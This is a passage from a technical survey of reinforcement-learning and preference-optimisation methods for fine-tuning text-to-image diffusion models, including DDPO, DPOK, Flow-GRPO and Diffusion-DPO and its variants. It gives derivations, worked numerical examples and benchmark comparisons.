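To take more than one update from a batch, DDPO uses the importance ratio, $\rho_t = p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,/\,p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The gradient of $\rho_t A$ is $\rho_t A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, which is the term from before with the correction for old images built in. Training can therefore maximise the sum of $\rho_t A$ over the steps. The danger is that it would keep pushing up the probability of a lucky step, far beyond the region where images from the old model say anything about the new one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which DDPO borrows, removes the incentive by clipping the ratio:

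$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_t A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\Big)\right]$$

For a step with a positive advantage, the objective is constant once $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, so making the step more likely no longer increases it. If $\rho_t$ is below $1-\varepsilon$, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can still raise the ratio. With a negative advantage, the objective is constant below $1-\varepsilon$, and the gradient can still lower a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$.

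Black and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, much smaller than the 0.2 common elsewhere in reinforcement learning. They divide the 256 images into four batches of 64 and make one update with each, so the last batch comes from a model three updates old. Even within these limits, the correction is incomplete because the ratio adjusts for the choice made at one step but not for the different noisy images the changed model would have reached.

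DDPO was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four rewards: small file size, large file size, an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, and agreement with the prompt. To score agreement, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. On the first three tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images, and the clipped version did slightly better than the single-update version. For the prompt "wolf", the aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. The aesthetic training used 45 animals, and the gains carried over to 38 others and, to a lesser degree, to household objects. These tests were narrow and used very short prompts. Trained on the reward alone, the model for large files ended up producing only noise.

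### DPOK: paying for distance from the starting model

DPOK adds the KL penalty as a sum over the denoising steps, which stands in for the divergence between finished images. To show that the sum is an upper bound, Fan and colleagues start from the divergence between whole trajectories. It can't be smaller than the divergence between finished images, because throwing away everything except the final image can't make two models easier to tell apart. Both models start from the same noise, and the logarithm again turns products into sums, so the trajectory divergence splits into steps:

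$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

Each term on the right compares two Gaussians. The update combines the policy gradient, weighted by 10, with the gradient of these terms, weighted by 0.01. It leaves out the part of the exact gradient that accounts for how changing one step changes the noisy images later steps start from, and therefore their penalties. This part takes a lot of computation, and Fan and colleagues found that training worked well without it.

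They also train a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from a noisy image. At each step, they subtract its prediction from the reward as a baseline. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

Most of the experiments trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each prompt, on 20,000 generated images. Before training, the prompt "Four roses" produced pictures of whiskey, because a brand has that name. After training, it produced pictures of flowers, and ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on many prompts used 50,000 images, a weaker penalty and the value function. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from the MS-COCO dataset and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from the DrawBench benchmark, while aesthetic scores barely changed.

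It remained unclear whether the penalty was necessary. When Fan and colleagues trained without it, the images for "A green colored rabbit" had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues then trained a single model on DPOK's four main prompts without the penalty and beat DPOK's reported scores on all four. However, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 scored images. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the learning rate and other settings also differed.

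### REINFORCE or PPO, and how many images per prompt

PPO reuses images but has more settings to get wrong and keeps more in memory, whereas REINFORCE is simple and uses each batch once. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, measured the trade-off on Stable Diffusion 2 and proposed a combination, leave-one-out PPO (LOOP). It keeps the clipped objective but draws $K$ images for each prompt, and it compares each image with the average of the others:

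$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

DDPO's running average includes rewards from earlier versions of the model. The leave-one-out average uses only images from the same version and excludes the image being scored, because including it would bias the estimate.

The test was T2I-CompBench, which checks whether attributes end up on the right objects. These are average rewards on unseen prompts:

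| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| REINFORCE | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO (PPO) | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP, 2 images per prompt | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP, 3 images per prompt | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
| LOOP, 4 images per prompt | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

PPO outperformed REINFORCE on colour, shape and texture. In a separate experiment, PPO without clipping was less stable and reached a lower final score. The simple baseline gave a clear improvement only on texture. With four images per prompt, LOOP outperformed DDPO by 15.2% on colour and 18.1% on shape.

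For that last result, Gupta and colleagues define sample efficiency by the number of prompts. With four images per prompt, LOOP therefore generates four times as many images as DDPO for the same number of prompts, and training takes longer. With two images per prompt, it only ties with DDPO. The result is good evidence for generating several images per prompt when prompts or time-consuming data preparation are the bottleneck. When image generation is the bottleneck, as it often is, the table doesn't show that LOOP is the better choice.

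### Flow-GRPO: making a deterministic sampler random

Policy-gradient training of this kind does not work directly on a flow-matching model, because the sampler moves from $x_t$ to $x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $h$ is the step size, without adding noise. Different starting noise still gives different images, some with higher rewards, but each step has only one possible outcome given $x_t$, so there is no random choice that training could make more likely when the reward is high.

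Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by adding noise at each step together with a correction that cancels its effect on the overall distribution. Write $p_t(x)$ for the density of noisy images at time $t$. Random noise of strength $\sigma_t$ spreads this density out at the rate $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$. A drift of $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$, which moves images towards denser regions, changes the density by

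$$-\nabla\cdot\Big(\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,p_t\nabla\log p_t\Big) = -\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$$

and the two cancel exactly. Individual trajectories become random, while the set of noisy images at every $t$ keeps the same distribution (the same marginals, in the usual term).

The drift requires $\nabla\log p_t$, and the network already contains it. Since $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and $v=\epsilon-x_0$, the combination $x_t+(1-t)v$ equals $\epsilon$. So $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image, and $\nabla\log p_t$ is minus that estimate divided by $t$. The random step is therefore

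$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

with fresh Gaussian noise $z$ and a noise level $a$. Take a pixel with $x_t=0.4$ and $v_\theta=0.6$ at $t=0.5$, with $h=0.1$ and $a=0.7$. The ordinary sampler moves it to 0.34. The estimated noise is 0.7, so the correction subtracts another 0.034, and the random sampler draws the next value from a Gaussian with mean 0.306 and standard deviation 0.22. Now the step has a probability, and everything in the clipped objective applies.

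At a noise level of $a=0.1$, the images hardly differ and learning is slow. Learning speeds up as $a$ increases to about 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brings no further benefit. Still larger values degrade the images so badly that every reward is zero and training fails.

### The group advantage

The other half of the name comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. For each prompt the model draws a group of $G$ images, and the advantage of each is

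$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Normalizing rewards within a group of images replaces the value function, so there is no second network to train. Suppose four images are generated for "a photo of four giraffes", with a reward of 1 for the right number of giraffes and 0 otherwise, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1, 1. Training makes every denoising step that produced the two correct images more likely and every step that produced the two wrong ones less likely. LOOP would give the wrong images −2/3 and the correct ones 2/3, because it subtracts the mean reward of the other three images and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

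If all four rewards are 0, or all four are 1, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so code usually adds a tiny constant to it.) The model then learns nothing from the reward on these four images, because the prompt is either too hard or already too easy.

Both cases occur in practice. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues note that training on this prompt alone would probably never have helped. The model improved on it only because it was also learning from easier prompts. At the other extreme, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws a single requested object correctly 98% of the time. If each image succeeds independently, about 62% of groups of 24 would contain no failures. Liu and colleagues left single-object prompts out of training and gave the largest share of prompts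 to relative position, where the model was right only 24% of the time.

Rewards that are almost equal cause a different problem. A group with rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 also gets advantages of −1, −1, 1, 1, so a difference that may be only scorer error counts as much as the difference between failure and success. LOOP's advantages would be about ±0.007. In a small test on aesthetic scores, Gupta and colleagues found LOOP slightly ahead of GRPO, which fits this concern but is too little evidence to settle it.

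### Training with 10 steps, sampling with 40

Flow-GRPO puts the group advantage into the clipped objective and subtracts the KL penalty, which for a flow-matching model reduces to a weighted squared distance between the velocities predicted by the trained and reference models. The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to generate images. At the usual 40 steps per image, a group of 24 images requires 960 passes through the network.

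Liu and colleagues cut sampling during training to 10 steps, or 240 passes, and kept 40 steps for actual use. The 10-step images are visibly worse, with shifted colours and blurred detail. This does little harm because the advantage depends only on comparisons within a group, and all the images in a group are generated in the same number of steps. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Cutting to five steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

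They trained a separate model for each of three rewards:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, relative position | 24% | 99% |
| GenEval, colours on the right objects | 52% | 86% |
| Accuracy of rendered text | 59% | 92% |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The GenEval result put a fairly small open model ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 84%, but the small model had the advantage that its training prompts and reward both came from GenEval. Two further tests measured how well the skill generalises. With object types left out of training, accuracy still rose from 64% to 90%. The other test used T2I-CompBench++, a newer version of the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues used, whose objects and relations are quite different from GenEval's. There, the score for positions in the picture plane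 rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and colour rose from 0.799 to 0.838, while texture slipped from 0.734 to 0.724. The model therefore learned something general about placing objects, but much less about properties that the reward didn't measure. The KL penalty contributed to these results, since models trained without it reached the same accuracy but produced worse images.

### Repairs since 2025

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. Many of them address two weaknesses that go back to DDPO: every step gets the same credit, and every image requires a full run of the sampler. The figures below come from this survey.

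Mixed sampling adds noise at only some of the steps. MixGRPO uses the random sampler and the policy update only inside a short window that slides along the trajectory during training. It uses the fast deterministic sampler at all other steps. Its quickest variant cuts training time by 71% with similar results. G²RPO adds noise at a single step per round. If two images share their starting noise and differ only in the noise added at step 6, that step must account for the difference in their rewards. E-GRPO concentrates the noise on the steps where the model's output is most uncertain.

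Branching saves computation by having several images share their early steps. Generating eight images separately, with 10 steps each, takes 80 passes through the network. If they share the first five steps and then split, they take 5 + 8 × 5 = 45. Comparing the branches is also fairer, because everything before the split is identical. TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times faster this way. BranchGRPO cuts training time by 55% compared with DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO that uses a constant noise strength, and improves alignment by 16%. However, branching reduces variety. Images that split late have the same layout, so the model can learn little about layout from them.

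Per-step credit replaces the single advantage with one for each step. The model can predict the finished picture directly from any noisy image. DenseGRPO scores these predictions and credits each step with the change in score. If the predicted picture scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 at four successive points, the steps between them earn 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4, so the step that made the picture worse is no longer rewarded for the good final result. This takes many more calls to the scorer, which also has to score blurry predictions. VGPO learns a value function instead, much as DPOK did, and Chunk-GRPO gives neighbouring steps a shared advantage because the choices made at those steps are closely related.

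DenseGRPO's reported gains are modest, from 22.5 to 23.1 on PickScore and from 0.71 to 0.74 on GenEval. Its Flow-GRPO baseline is far below the GenEval score of 0.95 in the original Flow-GRPO paper, so the settings must have differed, and this comparison is not evidence that per-step credit would improve a fully trained model.

Other fixes address groups whose rewards are too similar. Pro-GRPO generates extra images and keeps a varied subset, while SuperFlow generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary and fewer for the rest. The main risk when rewards are similar is probably the amplified scorer error described above. Liu and colleagues' GRPO survey describes the problem as a gradient close to zero, but dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages to full size unless the rewards are exactly equal.

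As training goes on, the average importance ratio drifts below 1, so the ratio for a step with a positive advantage must increase more before it reaches the upper clipping limit. GRPO-Guard re-centres the ratios so that clipping constrains updates as intended.

Black and colleagues justified DDPO by arguing that exact probabilities for single steps are better than the bound on a whole image's log-probability, which reward-weighted training uses. A later study, listed in the survey as GRPO-ELBO-ODE, varied the objective, the probability estimate and the sampler separately. The bound did better than the step probabilities in nearly every combination, and training reached 95% on GenEval in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as Flow-GRPO. DDPO's early lead over reward-weighted training may therefore have had another cause. DDPO's advantages can be negative, so it learns from bad images as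 well as good ones, while the weights in reward-weighted training are never below zero. DDPO also generated new images after every 256, while reward-weighted training did so after every 10,000. But when Black and colleagues tried more frequent batches for reward-weighted training, these helped only up to a point, so the negative advantages are the likelier explanation.

### What the strategy needs and what it costs

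Policy-gradient training needs a reward for each image, which can come from any source. The rewards must differ between images for the same prompt, and the generator must already succeed sometimes.

Policy gradient training uses many images. DPOK used 20,000 for a single prompt, and DDPO took about four hours to get through 50,000 on a 2023 cluster of Google's AI chips. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on 24 A800 graphics processors. Every image also requires a call to the scorer, so a slow or expensive scorer can account for most of the training time or expense.

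Good engineering can reduce some of the time and memory this training needs. Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026) put Flow-GRPO and several competitors into one code base, *Flow-Factory*, and trained the larger model FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward. On eight H200 processors, one training step took 144 seconds. Because the prompts recur and the text encoders stay frozen, they encoded every prompt once before training and moved the encoders off the processors. That cut the time to 83 seconds per step and peak memory from 61 to 53 gigabytes per processor.

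## Training on preference pairs: Diffusion-DPO and its variants

Policy-gradient training spends most of its time generating and scoring images. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can avoid both steps by training on pairs of images that someone has already compared. It turns each comparison into a training loss much like the denoising loss used in pretraining. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators the same year as Diffusion-DPO.

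### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, whose optimum is $p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x_0,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Here $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all images add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible image. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. With the model under training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$, the loss for a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$ is

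$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket acts as a reward, and papers call it the implicit reward. Suppose training has made the winner twice as likely as under the reference model and the loser half as likely. At $\beta=1$ the difference is $\ln 2+\ln 2\approx 1.39$, so the formula gives an 80% probability that people choose the winner, and the loss is 0.22. This is the same calculation as fitting a reward model to the annotators' choices, except that the generator is also the reward model.

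A language model can compute $p_\theta$ directly by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, but a diffusion model can't because too many denoising trajectories lead to the same finished image.

### From image probabilities to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO avoids this obstacle in four steps. This account follows *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

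1. **Penalise whole trajectories.** The KL divergence between trajectories, the upper bound familiar from DPOK, replaces the divergence between finished images. The implicit reward becomes the average of $\beta\log\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})/p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big)$ over the trajectories that could have led to the image, and the logarithm splits into a sum over $T$ steps.
2. **Move the average outside.** The loss is now $-\log\sigma$ of an average over trajectories and steps, so computing it exactly would require all of them at once. Since $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality applies: its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values. If two steps have margins of 1 and 5, the loss at their average, 3, is 0.049, while the average of their losses is 0.160. Training minimises the larger quantity, which it can estimate from one random step at a time.
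3. **Add noise instead of tracing the path back.** The average still runs over the noisy images from which the model would have reached this particular picture, and nobody can sample those exactly. Diffusion-DPO simply adds noise to the finished picture, as pretraining does. This is an approximation and comes with no guarantee that the result is still a bound.
4. **Compare predictions of the noise.** Every step is a Gaussian, so the comparison between the two models reduces to the difference between their squared errors.

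Let $s^w$ and $s^l$ be the reductions in error on the winner and the loser, measured by the score that TPO and SAIL also use: the reference model's squared error minus the trained model's. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(B\,(s^w-s^l)\big)\big]$$

where $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weighting factor. It has to be large because the differences in error are tiny: Li, Xu and colleagues use 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for SDXL in their own variant of the loss. For a flow-matching model, the error in the velocity takes the place of the error in the noise.

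One Diffusion-DPO update uses a pair of images, a random timestep $t$ and some noise. The trained model and the reference model each predict the noise in both images, which takes four forward passes before the gradient step. Flow-GRPO takes 240 forward passes to generate one group of 24 images, before computing an update.

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2, which cover 58,960 prompts. They released both models, which later papers use as baselines. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Li, Xu and colleagues found that PickScore rose from 20.66 to 21.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 22.03 to 22.56 for SDXL. In both cases, the tuned model's image beat the original's on about three prompts in four.

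### How the loss can fall while the preferred image gets worse

The loss depends only on the difference between $s^w$ and $s^l$. Take $B=1000$ and a pair on which the reference model's errors are 0.102 for the winner and 0.120 for the loser:

| State of the model | Winner's error | Loser's error | $s^w$ | $s^l$ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.102 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
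| Winner improves, loser gets worse | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Both get worse | 0.104 | 0.125 | −0.002 | −0.005 | 3 | 0.049 |

A higher error roughly means that the model is less likely to produce the image. In the last row, the preferred image has become less likely, yet the loss is exactly as low as when that image became more likely.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed this while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Both errors tended to rise as the margin grew. With longer training, PickScore and HPS v2 rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. The same problem occurs in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected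 answer towards zero. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which also concerns language models, a training step makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the current model implies. An answer that won one comparison but would lose most others can therefore become less likely.

In an image generator the winner suffers because the same weights denoise both pictures. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight on the loser's part of the update, which is 1 in Diffusion-DPO. To a first approximation, one step changes the winner's error by

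$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

If $\|g_w\|^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=8$, then $\lambda=1$ makes the bracket −4 and the winner's error goes up. Any $\lambda$ up to 0.5 prevents this. Diffusion-SDPO recalculates the limit at every step and shrinks the loser's gradient accordingly. Using the full gradients raised the time per step from 183 to 314 seconds, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the network's output, which add about one second, and multiply the limit by a safety factor $1-\mu$. These are their results on HPS v2 prompts:

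| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary training on the winners | 21.68 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 21.74 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, imitating the winning images beats Diffusion-DPO by a wide margin. This is probably because the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 came from an early SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so copying them already improves the model. SDXL has little to gain from copying these images, and imitation makes it worse. Imitation may also explain some of Diffusion-SDPO's gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 for that model, so when the two gradients are equal, only a tenth of the loser's gradient remains and the method comes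 close to imitation. The improvement on SDXL is smaller but is better evidence that the safeguard works.

Two other methods protect the winner. MaPO drops the reference model and gives the winner a fixed weight, while DPOP, designed for language models, filters updates by a threshold. In Fu and colleagues' implementations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, MaPO reached a PickScore of 21.24 and DPOP reached 21.44.

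### Giving the loss somewhere to stop

The Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected images grows, so it has no finite optimum. For example, doubling the margin from 3 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. Two newer methods, DMPO and Diffusion LAIR, do have a finite optimum.

DMPO (divergence minimisation preference optimisation) came out of a theoretical result. Li, Xu and colleagues show that, with many samples per prompt from the reference model, Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$ between trajectories. That divergence is large wherever the ideal model $p^*$ would often produce something that the trained model rarely does, so a network of limited capacity spreads itself over everything people like. DMPO minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$, which penalises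 the model for producing what the ideal model would avoid. (*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) had already opened preference training to a wider family of divergences.) Let $q=\sigma\big(B(s^w-s^l)\big)$ be the chance that the trained model gives to the winner being chosen. The DMPO loss is

$$q\,\ln\frac{q}{1-\alpha}+(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{\alpha}$$

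It reaches zero when $q=1-\alpha$. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use $\alpha=0.01$, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6. Increasing the margin further raises the loss again.

Li, Xu and colleagues compared Diffusion-DPO with DMPO in a small experiment with points on a plane, where 60% of the preferred points lay around one centre and 40% around another. The Diffusion-DPO model spread its points fairly evenly between the two clusters, while the DMPO model concentrated on the larger one. That concentration is an improvement if the smaller cluster is noise, but if the cluster represents a minority's taste, DMPO suppresses that taste.

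On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO reached a PickScore of 21.65 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, well above Diffusion-DPO's 21.06. The lead was smaller on stronger models, at 22.64 against 22.56 on SDXL and 22.94 against 22.81 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* reports in its conference abstract that DMPO beats all baselines by at least 64.6% in PickScore. This figure is a win rate rather than a gain in the score, and means that with Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO's image had a higher PickScore than each baseline's on at least 64.6% of prompts. Against Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, the win rate was between 51% and 56%.

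In their own implementation of DMPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues found no advantage in PickScore (both methods scored 21.31) but a higher ImageReward (0.32 against 0.17). The settings differed, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the result depends on tuning. DMPO also doesn't solve the problem of the winner getting worse. Its loss still depends only on the margin, so both trained models in the worked example have the same loss, and Fu and colleagues saw the winner's error drift upwards with DMPO too.

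Diffusion LAIR, which Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) presented in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* in May 2026, sets a target for every image separately. It works on a whole group of $N$ images for one prompt, each with a score from a reward model:

1. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
2. Subtracting $1/N$ from each share gives a weight $w_i$, which is positive for images above the group's baseline and negative for the rest.
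3. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the reduction in error on image $i$. The optimum is $s_i^*=N w_i/(2\lambda)$. Suppose three images have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233, and at $\lambda=100$ their targets are 0.004, −0.0005 and −0.0035. Training leaves the middle image almost alone, whereas pairwise training would push it up in one comparison and down in another.

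The squared term also distinguishes the two trained models in the worked example. Both have the same margin, so the first part of the loss is the same, but the sum of squares is 0.000005 when the winner improves and 0.000029 when both images get worse.

Wang and colleagues grouped the Pick-a-Pic v2 images by prompt and scored them all with PickScore before training. On prompts from the Human Preference Dataset, their trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 22.07 on PickScore, compared with 21.23 for Diffusion-DPO, and their SDXL scored 23.03, compared with 22.95. GenEval accuracy rose from 42.4% to 51.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 55.1% to 59.2% on SDXL, though SDXL got worse at counting. Diffusion-DPO reached 43.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 57.2% on SDXL. Training took about 24 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 140 for SDXL.

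Part of this advantage comes from the labels, because Diffusion-DPO learned from people's individual choices, while LAIR learned from PickScore, which is also one of the test metrics. In ablations on PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 test prompts, full LAIR scored 21.99, a version that used only the identity of the best image scored 21.94, and a version that used only the ranking scored 21.73. Knowing which image is best accounts for most of the gain, and the size of the score gaps adds a little.

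### Approval of single images

People click "like" on single images far more often than they compare two. Diffusion-KTO, which Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) presented in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, learns from such verdicts. For an image $x_0$ and a random step it maximises

$$\sigma\!\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}-Q_{\text{ref}}\right)\right)$$

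where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-ratio over a batch of unrelated images, or zero if that average is negative. The S-shaped curve comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and respond less and less to each further gain or loss. For training, this means that an image far from the reference point in either direction hardly changes the weights. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues also tried curves that were concave or convex throughout, and the S-shape worked best.

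Diffusion-KTO was tested on Pick-a-Pic v2, with every image that had won at least one comparison counted as liked and the rest as disliked. This gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO on 62% of prompts by PickScore and 78% by ImageReward, but only 52% by HPS v2. In the later comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues, Diffusion-KTO's PickScore of 21.20 was no better than the 21.24 from imitating the winning images. Because the "likes" came from comparisons, the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on real clicks, which also depend on who happened to see an image.

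### Which steps and regions get the credit

Diffusion-DPO applies the preference label for the finished image to every denoising step and every part of the image. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that D3PO does the same. However, D3PO trains on the steps the model took to generate the image, so it doesn't have to approximate them by adding noise to the finished image. It treats denoising as a sequence of decisions and gives each step a value. At the optimum, that value is $\beta\log\big(p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)$, so the DPO loss can be applied to single steps, whose probabilities are easy to compute.

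**Early steps.** *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (Yang, Chen and Zhou, 2024) presents temporal DPO, which gives more weight to the start of the trajectory, where the outline of the picture forms. The $k$-th step after the first has $\gamma^k$ times the weight of the first. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight. With $\gamma=1$, all steps have equal weight and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

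Unlike in DPO, the constants $Z$ don't cancel in this derivation, because each step has its own $Z$, which depends on the noisy image at that step, and the winner and the loser pass through different noisy images. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is strong enough, an equivalent reward exists for which the winner's constants are at least as large as the loser's. Leaving out all the constants then gives a lower bound on the probability of the observed choice, and training maximises that bound.

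**A verdict at every step.** A picture can win overall although some of its steps were worse than the loser's. SPO (step-by-step preference optimisation) therefore judges the steps themselves. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), one step goes as follows:

1. From the current noisy image, draw several candidates for the next one.
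2. A preference model trained on noisy images picks the best and the worst.
3. The DPO loss makes the best candidate more likely and the worst less likely.
4. A random candidate, not the best, becomes the starting point for the next step.

Both images in a pair come from the same noisy image after one denoising step, so only that step can explain the difference between them. SPO skips the earliest steps, where the image is too noisy to judge. TailorPO, a 2025 method that Wu and colleagues list under DPO, also evaluates intermediate steps.

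Candidates that share a starting point look much alike, so training focuses on fine detail. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) criticises SPO for favouring texture and lighting over layout and for doing little to improve prompt following. The GenEval figures compiled by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this criticism. SPO raised SDXL's score from 55.1% to only 55.4%, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 57.2%. The critique also notes that SPO needs random steps, which flow-matching models don't normally have. Flow-GRPO's random sampler should remove that obstacle.

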